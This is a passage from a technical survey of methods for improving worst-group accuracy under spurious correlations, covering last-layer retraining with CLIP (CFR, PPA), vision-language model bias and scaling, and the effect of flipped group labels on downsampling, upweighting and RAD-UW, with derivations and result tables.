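| TLDR | 92.1% | 85.4% | 90.0% | 81.8% | 24.7% |

With ResNet-50, retraining the last layer on words scored within one point of retraining it on annotated images for Waterbirds and within three points for CelebA. With the transformer, TLDR beat DFR by nine points on CelebA but trailed it by twelve on SpuCoAnimals. TLDR's lead on CelebA is probably due largely to a poor DFR run, since DFR's worst-group accuracy of 72.3% is far below its usual result and its mean accuracy was only 79.3%.

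TLDR still needs some annotation, because it uses a validation set with group labels to choose its settings. Someone who has such a set could also fit DFR to it, so TLDR is most useful when there are enough annotated images for tuning but too few for fitting a new layer, as in Qiu and colleagues' test with five labelled images. SSA (spread spurious attribute) instead trains a predictor of the spurious feature on the annotated validation images, uses it to label the whole training set, and then retrains the full model with GroupDRO.

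The number of words affects TLDR's WGA more than the treatment of the gap does. Using 50 words per category instead of 200 lowered WGA on Waterbirds from 92.1% to 88.7%. Dropping the constraint and adding the mean gap to each text embedding lowered WGA by about a point on each dataset, to 91.1% on Waterbirds and 84.2% on CelebA.

### Retraining the last layer of CLIP

When the network to repair is CLIP itself, no map between spaces is needed. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues) plots CLIP's embeddings of the Waterbirds images in two dimensions. The images cluster by background rather than by bird, both before and after ERM training. The paper then keeps CLIP's encoders frozen and compares several ways of training the final projection layer, so GroupDRO in this comparison is also a last-layer method. CheXpert is a collection of chest X-rays. The task is to recognize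 healthy patients, and the groups combine race and gender.

| Dataset | CLIP network | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO | CFR |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 75.1% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 57.9% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 88.2% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 52.8% | 82.2% | 84.1% | 73.7% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 23.3% | 85.6% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| CheXpert | ResNet-50 | 18.5% | 60.6% | 68.3% | 54.4% |
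| CheXpert | ViT-L/14 | 14.1% | 68.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% |
| MetaShift | ResNet-50 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 81.5% |
| MetaShift | ViT-L/14 | 89.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.7% |

DFR improved on ERM in all eight rows, by 3 to 62 points. These gains are consistent with the plots, because a two-dimensional plot mostly reflects what varies most across the images, here the background, but a linear classifier can still use a direction along which the images vary less.

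Contrastive feature recalibration (CFR) is You and colleagues' method for data without group labels. It trains CLIP's projection layer by ERM and collects the training images that the resulting model misclassifies. It then trains the layer again to move those images towards the centre of their class and away from images of other classes. The centre is a running average of images that the pretrained model classifies correctly. A second loss does the same with pairs of images from the whole training set, to keep the layer from overfitting to the few misclassified ones. Without the second loss, WGA on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 fell from 76.9% to 69.7%.

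CFR beat AFR, JTT and Correct-N-Contrast on all eight combinations of dataset and network. It beat DFR, which has group labels, on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and on MetaShift with the transformer, but trailed it elsewhere, including by 8.6 points on CelebA with ResNet-50. CFR can greatly reduce mean accuracy. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, its mean was 77.6%, compared with 94.1% for ERM and 83.8% for DFR.

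### Project-Probe-Aggregate

CFR finds minority images through the classifier's errors but does not use CLIP's ability to embed class names. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA; Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the class names to make those errors more informative. It trains only linear layers on frozen CLIP embeddings.

**Project.** PPA embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a waterbird" for each class, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix $Z$, and removes those directions from every image embedding $x$:

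$$\Pi x = \big(I - Z^\top (Z Z^\top)^{-1} Z\big)\, x .$$

It then trains a linear classifier on what is left, correcting for unequal class sizes. Much of the information about the bird is gone, so the classifier has to rely on the background.

The two-feature example from the section on DFR shows the effect. The bird feature is ±1, the background feature is ±2, and the two agree in 95% of the images. A regression of the class on both features gives the bird a weight of 1 and the background a weight of 0. Without the bird feature, the background's weight becomes 1.8/4 = 0.45, which is the average of class times background divided by the average squared background. Every image on water then scores +0.9 and every image on land −0.9, so the classifier misclassifies exactly the two minority groups.

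Zhu and colleagues prove a general version for linear regression. If $\gamma$ is the weight of the spurious feature before the projection and $\gamma'$ its weight afterwards, then

$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s},$$

where $r_s$ is the part of the spurious feature that the remaining core features cannot predict, and $r_o$ is the same for the contribution of the removed core features. The weight rises whenever the two are positively correlated, as the bird and its background are.

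On the Waterbirds training set with CLIP's ResNet-50, PPA flagged about 102 images, including 45 of the 56 in the worst group, waterbirds on land (80.4% recall, 44.3% precision). JTT flagged about 183 images, including 44 from that group. PPA's precision is thus close to that of the hypothetical labeller in the first section, which identified the background correctly 95% of the time.

**Probe.** Each class now has two pseudo-groups, the images that the biased classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. PPA trains a second linear layer to predict the pseudo-group $\hat g$ instead of the class. With $h_g$ the score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ the group's share of the training data, the loss is

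$$-\ln \frac{\exp(h_{\hat g} + \tau \ln \beta_{\hat g})}{\sum_{g} \exp(h_g + \tau \ln \beta_g)} .$$

The added term favors large groups during training. With $\tau = 1$ and the true Waterbirds groups, the term would be $\ln(3498/56) = 4.1$ larger for landbirds on land than for waterbirds on land, and the layer would have to learn a higher score for the small group to compensate. PPA removes the term at test time, so the small group keeps its higher score.

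The aggregation step sums the weight vectors of the groups in each class, so the final classifier is an ordinary last layer with one weight vector per class. Because the layer is linear, this is the same as summing the group scores.

### What the optimality proof covers

Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as Bayes optimal, meaning that no classifier could have a lower expected balanced group error, which is the average of the error rates over all groups. Minimizing this average does not necessarily maximize WGA. For example, a classifier with error rates of 0%, 0%, 0% and 20% has a lower balanced error than one with 6% in every group (5% against 6%), but also a lower WGA (80% against 94%).

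There is also a gap in the proof. The rule that minimizes the balanced group error is

$$\hat y(x) = \arg\max_y \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}(y)} \frac{P(g \mid x)}{P(g)},$$

where $\mathcal{G}(y)$ is the set of groups in class $y$. The last step replaces each ratio with its logarithm, and a sum of logarithms can rank the classes differently. Take four equally common groups and an image with a probability of 0.60 for waterbird on water, 0.01 for waterbird on land, 0.20 for landbird on water and 0.19 for landbird on land. The optimal rule compares 0.61 with 0.39 and answers "waterbird". Summing the logarithms gives −5.1 for waterbirds and −3.3 for landbirds, so PPA's rule would answer "landbird".

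The two rules agree when each group's corrected score is the sum of a class term and a background term, because the background term is then the same for both classes. Waterbirds nearly meets this condition, so the gap in the proof may matter little there.

### Results and the choice of weights to train

The table gives WGA on the three datasets in Zhu and colleagues' main comparison. Contrastive adapters are small networks trained on top of CLIP to bring the embeddings of same-class images closer together.

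| Method | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CLIP without training | 54.2% | 55.0% | 86.2% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 93.2% |
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 28.3% | 84.6% |
| DFR | 73.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 89.7% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| GroupDRO | 75.1% | 84.1% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 88.3% | 93.9% |
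| CFR | 76.9% | 73.7% | 81.5% | 88.2% | 84.8% | 93.7% |
| Contrastive adapters | 83.7% | 90.0% | 77.9% | 86.9% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% | 87.2% | 90.4% | 94.8% |

PPA leads in every comparison except Waterbirds with the transformer, where CFR, DFR and GroupDRO are ahead. Zhu and colleagues emphasize PPA's lead over CFR with ResNet-50, which is 17.4 points on CelebA, but its lead over the contrastive adapters in that setting is only 1.1 points.

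The baselines in this table are unreliable. ERM's WGA on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 is 7.9% here but 45.6% in the experiments of You and colleagues. The contrastive adapters reached 83.7% here but 69.9% in those experiments. PPA's gain over ERM is therefore weak evidence for the method, and its lead over the other methods depends on whose runs one trusts. PPA also chooses its training epoch and $\tau$ by WGA on an annotated validation set. BAR, a set of photographs of actions such as climbing and diving, has no validation set, so the last epoch was used. PPA still had the highest WGA there, 76.8% with ResNet-50, but CLIP without further training had 74.4%.

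Both of PPA's new components raise WGA. With ResNet-50, removing the projection lowered WGA from 84.3% to 81.6% on Waterbirds and from 91.1% to 70.0% on CelebA. Removing the head start for large groups lowered it to 54.4% on Waterbirds and 29.4% on CelebA. Giving the full method the true groups instead of pseudo-groups raised WGA only to 86.8% and 91.5%, so inferring the groups reduces WGA little on these datasets.

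Zhu and colleagues then used the same method to train different weights. Prompt tuning learns 16 word-like vectors that precede the class name in the input to CLIP's text encoder.

| Weights that PPA trains (CLIP ResNet-50) | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA | MetaShift WGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| linear layer | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| prompt vectors | 83.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| adapter | 78.2% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
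| two-layer network on frozen features | 83.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% |
| whole network | 83.7% | 91.8% | 89.5% |

Training the whole network instead of only the last layer gained 0.7 points on CelebA but lost 0.6 on Waterbirds and 1.3 on MetaShift. This is the most direct comparison so far between last-layer and full retraining with inferred groups, because the B2T and LADDER experiments also differed in their labels. The result agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group-robust training adds little to the features. However, it comes from a single network with no reported variation between runs, and differences this small could reverse in another run.

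In a further comparison, PPA reached 84.3% on Waterbirds and B2T reached 61.7%. The B2T figures are labeled "CLIP + B2T" and probably come from adding keywords to CLIP's prompts without any training. Kim and colleagues' GroupDRO network reached 90.7% with the same kind of keywords, so the comparison doesn't show that PPA's group labels are better.

### PPA's test with noisy labels

To test how sensitive PPA is to wrong groups, Zhu and colleagues picked a share of the training images at random and gave each a random pseudo-group within its class. They report that WGA stayed high when this share was below 10%.

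The test is milder than it sounds because each class has two pseudo-groups, so a random label matches the original half the time and 10% noise changes only about 5% of the labels. This noise is added to the errors already present in the pseudo-groups. Most importantly, the added errors are random, whereas a vision-language model is more likely to mislabel particular kinds of image.

### Shortcuts in the vision-language model itself

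CLIP also has strong shortcuts. Its zero-shot ViT-L/14 had a worst-group accuracy of about 27% on both Waterbirds and CelebA, half that of the smaller ResNet-50. Using the largest available model to provide the features and the labels therefore does not reliably weaken the shortcuts.

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested this in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* on 194 public models from 16 families. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion weights and were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs. Each model classified images by the closest text prompt, with no further training. The tests measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and WGA on CelebA, which has one shortcut, and UrbanCars, which has two. The table gives rank correlations across the models, where 1 means the larger model always does better and 0 means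 size makes no difference.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of weights | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Number of training pairs | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have more training data as well, so Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differ only in size. A larger model gained 2.6 points on average on ImageNet, lost 0.6 on CelebA and lost 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars result is better evidence that the effect of size is inconsistent than that larger models do worse. It comes from 26 comparisons, which are all the possible pairs within just 11 sets of models. WGA rose in 12 of them and fell in 13, and the changes were large. In one set, WGA went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as the model grew.

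Training data had a steadier effect. Models trained on a carefully filtered dataset of about 2 billion image-text pairs averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for a less filtered dataset of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the two averages cover different architectures, which may explain part of it.

Prompt wording also matters. With a set of 80 general templates, the correlation between size and WGA on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19, which is still weak but no longer negligible for 194 models. Some of the measured bias therefore comes from the prompts rather than the image features, and a new last layer would remove that part by replacing the prompts.

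These results concern classification, and a model that classifies poorly may still label groups well. For example, a model that misclassifies the hair color of blond men may still recognize them as men, and B2T only requires the latter. PPA even benefits when the model relies strongly on a shortcut, because this makes the minority images easier to find.

The danger is greatest when the same model supplies both the features and the labels, as in PPA. If CLIP embeds some blond men almost the same way it embeds blond women, its gender labels will be wrong for those men, and a last layer on its features will also struggle with them. The labels are then wrong for the images the repair needs, and the test with random labels cannot detect this.

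PPA's projection has a similar weakness, since CLIP's embedding of the word "waterbird" may contain some water. In the two-feature example, suppose the projection removes a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to the bird feature, tilted towards the background. What remains of an image is then $\cos\varphi$ times its background feature minus $\sin\varphi$ times its bird feature. The background determines the sign of this remainder only while $2\cos\varphi > \sin\varphi$, or up to about 63 degrees. Beyond that, the bird determines the sign, so the supposedly biased classifier gets every image right and PPA finds no minority group. The small gain from using true groups suggests that Waterbirds and CelebA are far from this point. Zhu and colleagues expect PPA to have trouble with X-rays, where CLIP's text encoder may have learned too little about the illness.

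PPA would have more difficulty with two shortcuts at once, because it splits each class into only two pseudo-groups. In UrbanCars, each class has four combinations of background and object, and Zhu and colleagues did not test PPA on that dataset. When people repair a vision-language model with its own labels, switching to a larger version of it for labelling is a poor safeguard against shared mistakes. A labeller trained on different, better-filtered data is more likely to make different mistakes. Checking a few dozen images from each inferred group by hand would show whether it does.

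## Flipped group labels in last-layer retraining

CLIP, captioning models and deliberately biased classifiers all mislabel some examples, but among the experiments so far, only PPA's noise test controlled how many. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) also controlled the number in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They took held-out data with annotated groups, flipped each example's spurious attribute with probability $p$, and refitted the last layer on the result. On CelebA, a flip changes the recorded gender but not the hair colour, so a blond man is recorded as a blond woman. The frozen features and class labels don't change, so any fall in worst-group accuracy comes from the flips.

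### How flips dilute the minority groups

Take two equally common classes and two values of the spurious feature. Each of the two minority groups makes up a share $\pi_0$ of the data, and each majority group makes up $1/2 - \pi_0$. After the flips, a group with a minority label contains the true members that kept their label, plus the majority examples of the same class that lost theirs. Its share of the data is

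$$\pi_0^{(p)} = (1-p)\,\pi_0 + p\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0\right).$$

With $\pi_0 = 2.5\%$ and $p = 5\%$, both terms equal 2.375%. The labelled group therefore makes up 4.75% of the data, and only half of its examples belong to it.

Downsampling cuts every labelled group to the size of the smallest one, so each supplies a quarter of the new data. The true share of each minority group is then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DS}}^{(p)} = \frac{\pi_0}{4}\left[\frac{1-p}{\pi_0^{(p)}} + \frac{p}{\tfrac{1}{2} - \pi_0^{(p)}}\right].$$

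The first term in the brackets represents minority examples with the correct group label, and the second represents the few that were mislabeled as majority and survive downsampling. In the example, these make up 12.5% and 0.07% of the new data, so each minority group makes up about 12.6% of the "balanced" data instead of 25%.

Half of the examples labelled as minority are mislabelled when $(1-p)\pi_0 = p(1/2 - \pi_0)$, which simplifies to $p = 2\pi_0$, the minority group's share of its own class. A labeller that is wrong 5% of the time is accurate enough for a group that makes up a third of its class, but not for one that makes up 5%.

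### The theorem

Stromberg and colleagues prove how this dilution affects WGA in a simplified model of the frozen features. Every group's features have the same covariance $\Sigma$ and are distributed symmetrically around the group's mean, as in a Gaussian. Changing the background shifts the mean by the same vector $\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}$ in both classes, and changing the class shifts it by the same vector $\Delta_{\mathrm{core}}$ on both backgrounds. The two vectors are perpendicular when distances are measured in units of the features' spread. The last layer is a linear classifier fitted with squared loss on unlimited data.

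Under these assumptions, downsampling and upweighting (which weights each example by the inverse of its labelled group's size) have exactly the same WGA. It falls smoothly as $p$ grows and reaches the ERM level at $p = 1/2$:

$$\mathrm{WGA}_{\mathrm{ERM}} \;\le\; \mathrm{WGA}_{\mathrm{DS}}^{(p)} = \mathrm{WGA}_{\mathrm{UW}}^{(p)}, \qquad 0 \le p \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The proof depends on the fact that a classifier fitted to downsampled data never uses the group labels themselves. Only the true mixture of groups matters, so flips have the same effect as an ERM fit on clean data with minority share $\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{DS}}^{(p)}$. Let $a$ and $b$ be the lengths of $\Delta_{\mathrm{core}}$ and $\Delta_{\mathrm{spur}}$ in standard deviations. The worst-group accuracy of such a fit is

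$$\mathrm{WGA}(\pi) = \Phi\left(\frac{a^2 - c\,b^2}{2\sqrt{a^2 + c^2 b^2}}\right), \qquad c = \frac{1 - 4\pi}{1 + 2\pi(1-2\pi)\,b^2},$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function if the groups are Gaussian. The number $c$ measures how much the classifier relies on the spurious feature. It is zero when $\pi = 1/4$, and the classifier then uses only the core feature.

The table shows this calculation for $\pi_0 = 2.5\%$, $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, where the background is easier to read from the features than the bird is.

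| Flip probability $p$ | True members in a labelled minority group | True share of each minority group after balancing | WGA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 100% | 25.0% | 93.3% |
| 1% | 83.9% | 21.0% | 92.1% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 12.6% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 32.1% | 8.2% | 81.7% |
| 20% | 17.4% | 4.7% | 70.1% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 54.5% |

At $p = 1/2$ the group labels are random, so every labelled group has the same mixture as its class and balancing achieves nothing. The first 20 points of noise lower WGA by 23 points, and the remaining 30 lower it by only 16.

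### False blond men and missed blond men

CelebA's validation set has 2,874 blond women and 182 blond men. Flipping 5% of the gender labels moves about 9 of the men into the women's group and about 144 of the women into the men's. The group labeled "blond men" then has 317 images, of which 173 (55%) show men. Downsampling takes 317 images from each of the four groups, and actual blond men make up 13.7% of the downsampled set.

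One of the two kinds of error contributes much more than the other. The next table shows each kind separately, with the labels for people who are not blond taken as correct except in the last row.

| Labelling errors | Images labelled "blond man" | Of which men | Blond men in the balanced data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| none | 182 | 182 | 25.0% |
| 5% of blond men labelled as women | 173 | 173 | 25.1% |
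| 50% of blond men labelled as women | 91 | 91 | 25.8% |
| 5% of blond women labelled as men | 326 | 182 | 14.0% |
| 5% of all gender labels flipped | 317 | 173 | 13.7% |

For a rare group, the figure to check is the labeller's precision, the share of examples given the group's label that belong to it. There are 16 times as many blond women as blond men, so a labeller that finds every blond man but mistakes one blond woman in twenty for a man has a precision of about 55%. Blond men's share of the blond half of the balanced data is about half the precision, so they make up about 27% of it, compared with 50% if the labels were perfect. A labeller that instead misses half of the blond men still produces balanced data, although with only half as many examples of the group that matters most.

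With flipped group labels, the last layer is still trained on about 174 of the 182 blond men, but with about 459 blond women instead of 182. The loss in worst-group accuracy comes from the blond men's smaller weight in training rather than from missing examples.

### The experiments

Stromberg and colleagues tested this on the four benchmarks and on CMNIST, a set of coloured digits where the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9 and the colour matches the class in 90% of the images. They trained a ResNet-50 or BERT by ERM, refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, and used the other half, with clean group labels, to choose the strength of the L1 penalty. Each figure is a mean over ten random draws of the noise. Their downsampling follows DFR, except that they fit the last layer on one balanced subset instead of averaging the fits from ten.

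| Dataset | Balancing by the noisy groups | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | downsampling | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| CelebA | upweighting | 86.1% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 78.7% |
| MultiNLI | downsampling | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.9% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| MultiNLI | upweighting | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.3% | 65.9% |
| CMNIST | downsampling | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 93.2% |
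| CMNIST | upweighting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| Waterbirds | downsampling | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Waterbirds | upweighting | 90.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| CivilComments | downsampling | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.3% |
| CivilComments | upweighting | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.9% | 80.8% | 80.7% |

Downsampling and upweighting have similar WGA at every noise level, as the theorem predicts. Whether flips do any damage depends on the dataset.

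The theorem assumes that classes are equally common, which isn't true of most real datasets. Even when the group labels are pure noise, balancing the labelled groups still balances the classes, so WGA can fall only as far as that of class-balanced retraining, which is often well above ERM's. In these experiments, class-balanced downsampling reached 74.5% on CelebA, 65.5% on MultiNLI, 91.5% on CMNIST, 91.4% on Waterbirds and 81.6% on CivilComments.

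On CivilComments and Waterbirds, this is about as high as the WGA with clean groups, so clean group labels add almost no WGA that flips could remove. As in LaBonte and colleagues' class-balancing experiments, the reason is that balancing the classes of these two held-out sets also roughly balances their groups. The Waterbirds validation set is the case $\pi_0 = 1/4$ in the formula, where flips in one direction cancel flips in the other. Neither result means that last-layer retraining tolerates bad labels, because a Waterbirds held-out set with the training set's proportions, where only 5% of waterbirds are on land, would be as vulnerable as CelebA's.

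On the other three datasets, downsampling loses accuracy at different rates as more group labels are flipped, which fits the rule that a group's tolerance for noise depends on its share of its class. In MultiNLI, sentences with a negation word are 2% of the entailment class and 3% of the neutral class. Blond men are 6% of their class in CelebA, and the rare colours are 10% of theirs in CMNIST. With clean group labels, downsampling beat class balancing by 8 points on MultiNLI, nearly 12 on CelebA and 4 on CMNIST. Flipping 5% of the labels reduced those leads by 5, 2 and 1 points respectively.

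The CelebA figures at 5% noise also agree with the 83.7% estimate from LaBonte and colleagues' experiment with different shares of blond men. But they are less precise than they look. In an appendix comparison, the same method, single-subset downsampling, reached 84.1% with clean labels and 76.4% at 10% noise, compared with 86.1% and 83.0% in the main results. Averaging ten subsets, as DFR does, raised the appendix figures to 87.3% and 79.2%. It also raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.8% at 5% noise but made no difference at 15%.

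When Hill and colleagues changed the group proportions of the held-out set, average accuracy stayed almost constant while WGA varied widely. Someone who retrains on inferred groups and checks only average accuracy could therefore miss a large drop in WGA.

### Ignoring the group labels

Stromberg and colleagues' own method does without group labels for the fit. RAD-UW (regularized annotation of domains, with upweighting) starts from the frozen features of the held-out data and works in two steps. It fits a linear classifier with a very strong L1 penalty and no balancing, and marks every example that this classifier gets wrong as a minority example. It then fits the final layer on all the data with a weight $c$ on the marked examples and 1 on the rest:

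$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(\tilde d_i)\, \ell\big(w^\top z_i + b,\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\tilde d_i$ is 1 for a marked example and 0 for any other.

The two-feature example from the section on DFR shows why the strong penalty biases the first classifier. When both weights are zero, the average logistic loss falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of weight on the bird and 0.9 per unit on the background. An L1 penalty keeps a weight at zero unless the loss falls faster than the penalty grows. A classifier with a penalty strength between 0.5 and 0.9 therefore uses the background alone and misclassifies exactly the two minority groups.

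SELF's misclassification version also selects misclassified examples, but it uses the errors of the original last layer, which may rely less on the shortcut. Replacing the L1 penalty in RAD-UW's first step with the more common L2 penalty, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero, lowered WGA from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments, but barely changed it on Waterbirds.

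The last column gives the lowest tested noise level at which RAD-UW's mean WGA beats both downsampling and upweighting by the noisy groups.

| Dataset | New last layer, no balancing | SELF, rerun | RAD-UW | RAD-UW leads from |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 44.3% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 10% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 64.0% | 68.5% | 10% |
| CMNIST | 91.8% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 15% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 92.8% | 92.5% | 0% |
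| CivilComments | 58.6% | 60.6% | 81.6% | 0% |

Stromberg and colleagues state in their abstract that RAD-UW beats methods that use group labels on several datasets with only 5% label noise. At that noise level, it beats both downsampling and upweighting only on Waterbirds and CivilComments, where it was already ahead by less than a point with clean labels and noise has no effect. Downsampling was still half a point ahead of RAD-UW on CelebA, as was upweighting on MultiNLI.

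The paper has also appeared under the title *For Robust Worst-Group Accuracy, Ignore Group Annotations*. That advice makes sense at 10% noise. Below 5%, which a good labeller of gender or backgrounds may achieve, the group labels are worth keeping on CelebA and MultiNLI. With clean labels, ignoring them lowers worst-group accuracy by 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 on MultiNLI. Stromberg and colleagues describe the drop as very small, but for MultiNLI they count SELF's published 72.2%, which they could not reproduce.

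RAD-UW also has an advantage in tuning. Its weight $c$ is chosen from five values (between 20 and 40 on CelebA) by WGA on the clean half of the validation set, while the weights for group upweighting are fixed at the inverse of the noisy group sizes. So RAD-UW also needs clean group labels for tuning, and it uses them to correct for its own labelling errors, which the methods it is compared with may not do.

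Errors in class labels, as opposed to group labels, can also sharply reduce the WGA of RAD-UW and SELF. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, flipped class labels in the held-out data. With 20% flipped, RAD-UW's WGA fell from 91.2% to 50.7% on Waterbirds and from 83.9% to zero on CelebA, and SELF's fell from 92.8% to 1.4% on Waterbirds. Both methods treat misclassified examples as minority examples, so they give extra weight to majority examples with the wrong class label. Stromberg and colleagues replace each class label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in feature space, which brought RAD-UW back to 89.9% on Waterbirds and 82.3% on CelebA. They expect this to work less well for group labels, because trained features cluster much more tightly by class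 than by group.

### How much weight a rare group should get

Upweighting by the inverse of a group's size is the standard choice, but it is optimal only with unlimited data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, derive the best weights for a linear regression in which two groups share their slopes but have different intercepts, $a_1$ and $a_0$. A large weight on a small group removes bias, but it also makes the fit depend heavily on a few examples. If the small group makes up a share $q_{\mathrm{tr}}$ of the $n$ training examples and $q_{\mathrm{te}}$ of the test distribution, its best share of the total weight is approximately

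$$q^* = \frac{q_{\mathrm{te}} + \eta\, q_{\mathrm{tr}}}{1 + \eta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\sigma^2 (d+1)}{n\,(a_1 - a_0)^2\, q_{\mathrm{tr}}(1 - q_{\mathrm{tr}})},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. Suppose a group has 5% of 1,000 training examples and counts for half of the test distribution, with $\sigma^2 = 1$ and intercepts one unit apart. The standard weight is 50%. The best weight is 41.5% with 10 features and only 19.4% with 100.

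For real networks, Holstege and colleagues fit the last layer on part of the data and search for the group weights that give the lowest loss on the rest. They report that this generally improves the worst-group accuracy of existing methods, with the largest gains when the dataset or the minority groups are small.

A 2025 result points the other way. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, look for the weight that minimizes the error of the worst class, for two Gaussian classes and a last layer with $\delta = d/n$ weights per example. If the rare class has a share $\pi_+$ of the data and the common one $\pi_-$, the best weight on the rare class under squared loss is

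$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The first term is the standard ratio of class sizes. The second is always positive, so the rare class's weight should exceed that ratio whenever data are limited. With a rare class of 20% and one parameter per five examples, the ratio is 4 and the best weight is 7. If the class means are four standard deviations apart, this weight gives each class an error of 5.5%, compared with 9.1% for downsampling, which discards 60% of the data. When $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, no weight makes the two errors equal, and the rare class always has the higher error.

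They tested the formula on photographs from CelebA, with straight hair as the rare class, and on trucks and aeroplanes from CIFAR-10. Instead of the full number of features, they used the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance, which was three for CelebA and two for CIFAR-10. With 20 held-out images, the formula's weight was clearly better than the standard ratio. With 1,000 CelebA images, neither weighting was the best.

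The two formulas differ partly because they serve different goals. Holstege and colleagues minimize an average loss, which a noisy fit increases. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar equalize the errors of two classes, which requires extra weight on the rare class because a small sample pushes the decision boundary towards it. Neither derivation accounts for wrong group labels.

Flips are another reason to increase the weight. At 5% noise on CelebA, true blond men and women would have equal influence if the images labelled "blond man" got about 92% of the blond class's weight, instead of half. At 10% noise, only 36% of those images show men, so no weight can equalize their influence. Tuning the weight on a small, clean validation set accounts for all of these effects. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) goes further and uses the group-labelled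 examples to learn weights for the training examples, instead of fitting the model directly to the group-labelled examples.

### Errors that depend on the image

Flips affect every group at the same rate, as do the random labels in PPA's noise test, so they are a poor model of the errors made by a captioner or CLIP. *BARACK* (2022) trains a group predictor on a few annotated examples, then retrains with the predicted groups. On all four datasets for which it reports the predictor's accuracy, the predictor's worst-group accuracy was below its average, by between 1.6 points (91.5% against 93.1%) and 15.6 points (67.9% against 83.5%).

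Labelling errors can do less harm when their rates differ between groups than when they are equal. Suppose a labeller treats blond hair as a sign of a woman, and mislabels 30% of CelebA's blond men but only 0.5% of its blond women. It is right about 97.7% of the blond images. Random flips with the same overall accuracy leave blond men with 18% of the balanced data, while the biased labeller leaves them with 23% because it rarely puts a woman in the men's group. A labeller with the opposite bias, which too often labels women as men, would do far more damage than its overall accuracy suggests.

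But flips remove blond men at random, while the biased labeller, like CLIP in the previous section, probably misses those who look most like the blond women. With the biased labeller, the last layer would then train on the easier men, and its WGA could be lower than we would expect from the balance of the data.

Errors that depend on the image can also be milder than flips. A blond woman whom CLIP takes for a man may have features close to a man's, and the last layer receives only the features. Her example can then help to break the link between hair colour and gender, though less than a real blond man's would. The probabilistic group labels of Ghosal and Li, mentioned in the section on keywords, can represent such borderline cases, while flips treat every wrong label as equally wrong.

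Keeping half of the validation set clean also differs from practice. If a language model labels all the held-out data, its errors also affect the choice of penalty and weight, and the measured WGA is no longer that of the true groups. Annotating a small set by hand avoids this, but blond men are less than 1% of the images in CelebA, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about nine of them. Sampling from the inferred groups and correcting their labels is more efficient, but it misses the blond men labelled as women unless the sample from that group is large.

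## Flipped group labels in full GroupDRO training

Downsampling and upweighting use the group labels once, to set how much each group counts in the fit. GroupDRO uses them at every step, because it sets each group's weight from the loss on the examples labelled as that group. Wrong labels therefore also distort the losses that determine these weights.

### What wrong labels do to the group losses

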